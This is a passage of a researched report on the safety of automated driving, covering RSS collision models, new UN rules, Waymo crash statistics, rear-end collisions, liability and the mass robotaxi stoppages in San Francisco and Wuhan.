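| RSS | 97.1% |

All three models would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and none would have avoided a further 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, whether the vehicle failed depends on which model the examiner uses. The program searched for collisions that the fuzzy model could avoid, so these shares do not describe real accidents. On recordings of German roundabouts, the fuzzy model would have avoided only 57.5 per cent, perhaps because a model that can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision on a curve.

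The UN rules on fully automated driving, which governments adopted on 24 June 2026, do not set numerical limits either. They require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

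One of the two instruments will become UN Regulation 185. It will not bind countries that have notified their disagreement, according to the United Nations notice.

A British proposal of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), gives two ways to apply the standard of a competent and careful driver: a reference driver, as in Regulation 157, or an approach based on behaviour. Manufacturers would also have to allow for differences between countries. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts planned to refine the official guidance at a meeting in September 2026.

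The original RSS researchers wanted regulators to choose the limits. Under the new rules, a manufacturer could choose its own value for b_max and defend it in the safety case. This lets the limits improve as data accumulate, but two companies could make different assumptions about the same driver on the same road.

Regulators also have to decide what counts as another road user. During the final drafting, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. The draft already described animal behaviour as specifically as it described the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether adding animals would mean that a vehicle had to respond to insects. They left the question for a later meeting.

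### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues examined how researchers state assumptions about cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and robots. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about safeguards that act during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type. An assumption could have several labels.

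| Category | Share of labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the mathematical model simplifies the system and how well it fits |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The surroundings, people, faults and outside tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | Motion, brakes and motors, starting states and timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and the recognition of objects |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27 per cent. Yet only 7.1 per cent of the labels on assumptions concerned the surroundings and other agents, which would include other drivers. Assumptions about human behaviour and about sensing each made up less than 6 per cent. Li and colleagues think many researchers take accurate sensing for granted, because safety guarantees depend on it far more often than researchers mention it.

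The survey cannot give the share of assumptions that go unstated, because nobody can count everything a paper leaves out. It also does not record whether anyone tested an assumption against data. The labels depend partly on judgement, and a second person checked only 10 to 20 per cent of them. Some gaps may be due to page limits rather than careless work.

The proofs for automated driving partly fit the pattern. Their assumptions about other vehicles are unusually clear, because other vehicles are their subject. But the pull-over theorem for changing speeds omits a necessary limit on the leader's braking, and most of the proofs assume perfect measurements of position and speed. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their guarantees require of sensors and show how the results change when the sensors get worse.

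### Checking an assumption while driving

A vehicle can check some assumptions against its sensor measurements and act when one fails. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) expresses the RSS rules in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities.

The notation gives a margin as well as a yes-or-no result. If the safe distance is 40.4 m, a gap of 43 m gives a margin of +2.6 m, and a gap of 38 m gives −2.4 m. The researchers used these margins to search simulated traffic for the worst violations by the ego vehicle. Onboard software could also use them as an early warning, and Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues found in an earlier study that such monitoring was efficient even in heavy traffic.

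How useful the warning is depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about others | What the ego vehicle can measure | When it can notice a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle behind keeps its distance | The gap and both speeds | Before anyone brakes |
| Others hold their speed | Changes in their speed | Shortly after the change starts |
| Others stay in their lane | Sideways movement | As the cut-in begins |
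| The car ahead brakes no harder than b_max | Its deceleration | Only during the emergency stop |

Sensor errors delay the second kind of warning. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, two readings of a constant speed can differ by 0.2 m/s. The ego vehicle then needs 0.2 s to be sure that a leader is braking at 1 m/s², and 2 s if the leader is braking at 0.1 m/s².

The pull-over design monitors the other vehicles' accelerations but not the distance to the vehicle behind, although the assumption about that distance is the easiest to check and one of the most often false. A vehicle that detects a tailgater can leave more room ahead, so that it never has to brake hard. In the worked example, a gap ahead of 59 m instead of 40 m lets the ego vehicle brake at 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The slow-reacting driver 18 m behind then comes no closer than about 8 m, instead of 2 m.

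The limit on emergency braking is the hardest to check, because a car that has never braked harder than 8 m/s² may still do so at the next queue. A single vehicle detects such a stop too late, but a manufacturer could collect these events from its whole fleet as part of the monitoring that the UN rules require. To show with 95 per cent confidence that cars brake harder than b_max in fewer than one case in a million, it would need about three million independent observations with no such stop, by the same statistical rule as before.

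## Crash and stoppage records of driverless vehicles

The pull-over theorem for changing speeds does not establish whether a driver behind hits the ego vehicle or whether the vehicle reaches its stopping place. Fleets of driverless taxis now produce records on both questions. These records show how other drivers behave around such vehicles, but they cannot confirm or refute a theorem because operators do not publish which proofs or fallback rules their vehicles use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, that the details of companies' safety testing are largely inaccessible to the public.

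### How researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact. In 41 per cent of the collisions reported by Waymo, the robotaxi company, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers report far less. According to NHTSA estimates that Waymo cites with its safety data, about a third of injury crashes and more than half of those with only property damage are never reported to the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

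Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company builds its human benchmark from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash figures to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report. By this measure, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 per cent (original calculation).

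The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Only 22 per cent would or might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive reports the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

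The overall rate was 68 per cent lower than for human drivers, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a rate 90 per cent lower for injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes. The institute also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busier districts its cars serve. Both comparisons rely on the company's own mileage figures, and no other operator publishes enough mileage to be included.

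### How often others hit a driverless car from behind

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, or 62 per cent, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.
- 13 happened while it was moving.
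- Six happened while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle.
- Four happened after it had stopped for a passenger to get in or out.
- In one, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles.

In one of the 48 crashes, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died. Half of the 48 happened at ordinary stops that any human driver would have made.

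According to Waymo's figures through June 2026, rear-end crashes make up most of its cars' crashes because the cars have so few of other kinds. The 62 per cent share therefore does not mean that others hit Waymos unusually often. The totals in the first row follow from the published rates.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes with an injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
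| Vehicles colliding at an intersection, with an injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another, with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| The same, with an airbag deployment | 57 | 34 | −41% |

Waymo has only about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers, but they make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'.

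These counts include both crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated them. Waymos hit the vehicle ahead at a rate 91 per cent lower than human drivers did, and were hit from behind at a rate 40 per cent lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used the same federal reports but included every operator and did not need mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The IIHS percentages imply a similar ratio of about 0.15.

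A rough calculation made for this report applies Jang's ratio to Waymo's newest figures. It suggests that in the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead in about 9 and were hit from behind in about 79, against a human benchmark of about 85 of each. On this estimate, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead about 89 per cent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only about 7 per cent less often. For airbag crashes, the same split gives about 6 per cent more hits from behind than the benchmark. Without Waymo's correction for unreported human injuries, the estimate for hits from behind in injury crashes would be 37 per cent above the benchmark.

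The gap between these results and the 40 per cent reduction is probably mostly due to how minor injuries are counted. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers left out cases in which somebody complained of pain but drove away. Empty cars have the opposite effect on the injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in crashes were empty.

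There is therefore strong evidence that driverless Waymos seldom run into the vehicle ahead, the type of crash that the one-lane theorem rules out. There is much weaker evidence that other vehicles hit them less often than they hit human-driven vehicles. Some drivers clearly violate even the weak form of the following-distance assumption, which is that nobody drives into the ego vehicle from behind.

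### Whether automated braking invites collisions

A car that brakes for things the driver behind does not see could be hit from behind more often, and some studies suggest this happens. According to Jang, Favarò and colleagues found that most crashes in Californian reports from 2014 to 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another car hit the automated one. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) cites work in which automated vehicles were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous than in conventional mode. A study of 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles found slightly more hits from behind than the human benchmark in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog.

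The Californian figure is a share of crashes, so it has the same weakness as the 62 per cent above. The comparison of driving modes is hard to interpret because people tend to use autonomous mode more in some kinds of traffic than in others. The Phoenix result is a rate, and it fits the estimate that others hit Waymos about as often as they hit anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that abrupt braking is not the main cause of rear-end collisions with Waymo cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 14 actual rear-end collisions from the company's early driving. In eight of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped for a traffic signal or sign or was slowing gradually. Among the 2025 and 2026 crashes, Understanding AI found only a couple that may have followed phantom braking (braking for something that is not there). In one, the car had stopped because it detected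 "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". In the other, it moved off, stopped again and put on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason.

However, operators write these descriptions themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle.

Jang also looked for signs that abrupt braking distorts the ratio of 0.121. If driverless cars stopped at odd moments, they should be stationary at impact more often than human-driven cars, yet in rear-end crashes 52 per cent of driverless cars were stationary, against 65 per cent of human-driven cars. But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so this check can miss crashes caused by abrupt braking. Data on how hard each car braked in the seconds before impact would show whether the ratio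 is distorted.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking provide a further comparison. Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions*, list studies, one covering 98 million vehicles, in which such systems roughly halved the number of times a car ran into the one ahead. Those estimates exclude crashes in which somebody hits the braking car, but automatic braking would have to raise the number of hits from behind by about half to cancel the benefit. Anowar and colleagues' own analysis of 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas found no link between forward-looking systems, such as automatic braking, and injury to either driver. Because it includes only crashes that happened, it cannot show whether the systems made crashes more or less likely.

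### Who is at fault in a rear-end crash

Traffic rules require drivers to leave room to stop, so the driver behind is usually presumed to be at fault in a rear-end collision. German courts treat the collision as prima facie evidence against that driver, and courts in many US states presume that the driver was negligent. The driver can rebut this, for example by showing that the car ahead had just cut in, had stopped in an unexpected place or had braked hard for no reason. Germany's traffic code forbids hard braking without a compelling reason, and courts can divide the damages between the two drivers if the driver ahead breaks this rule.

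Eberhart and colleagues rely on the usual presumption, but a very slight change in another vehicle's speed is enough to trigger their fallback, and a court might not consider that a compelling reason to brake.

A Chinese case shows that the presumption can fail. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that a driver on an elevated road could not avoid a robotaxi that had stopped there, and that the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability. The evidence is a single news report of one ruling. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that responsibility for a badly placed stop is complex. One test is whether stopping there was lawful, and another is whether an ordinary taxi would have done the same.

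Waymo does not publish who was at fault in its crashes because it regards fault as a legal question. Insurance claims are an indirect measure of fault. A study that Waymo cites found that, over 25 million driverless miles, the company had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers.

### Single vehicles that stopped in the wrong place

Most of the crashes to which Waymo's cars may have contributed involved stopping, according to Understanding AI. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it without trouble. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The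 truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain.

Goal-aware RSS was designed to avoid this outcome, but the road had no shoulder, so no rule could have led the car to one. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits the crash, because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The human benchmark also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the vehicle, but a vehicle that makes others swerve may cause more of these than its crash rate suggests.

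In March 2026, a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo reached the edge of its service area, braked abruptly and blocked a motorway ramp. It stood there for 45 minutes until a truck towed it away. Nobody crashed, but several cars had to swerve.

Moving to the roadside can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A theorem that guarantees safe gaps to other vehicles and a stop at the roadside would not have ruled out the dragging. In Arizona in November 2025, by contrast, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

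### When a whole fleet stops at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave these details:

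- 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help.
- After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest.
- Requests began to exceed normal levels markedly at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

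The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers as well as by dark signals. The company had at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. At least three Waymos hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The authority also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, not vehicles. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per vehicle.

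The proofs described earlier consider one ego vehicle with an on-board fallback. In San Francisco, the power cut led hundreds of cars to request help at once from the same group of people. An on-board fallback would have avoided the queue, but many cars stopping at once would still have blocked the streets. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. As with the lane-aware safety layer that Bansal and colleagues tested, reducing needless stops requires another assumption, in this case that the information about the power cut is correct.

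A larger failure followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into stopped cars, though no injuries were reported. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The early reports do not make clear whether the cars stopped because a fallback worked as designed or because the software failed.

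Data on everyday stops are only beginning to appear. When the CPUC, California's utilities commission, drafted new reporting rules, its robotaxi programmes did not yet require detailed information about stoppages, but filings now include it. For the second quarter of 2026, Platform Aeronaut, which tracks these filings, lists 935 rows of driverless stoppages and 50,433 rows of driverless trips for the operator Zoox. If each row is one event, that is about one stoppage for every 54 trips. A stoppage does not necessarily mean an abandoned trip, since most of the stopped cars in San Francisco later drove on.
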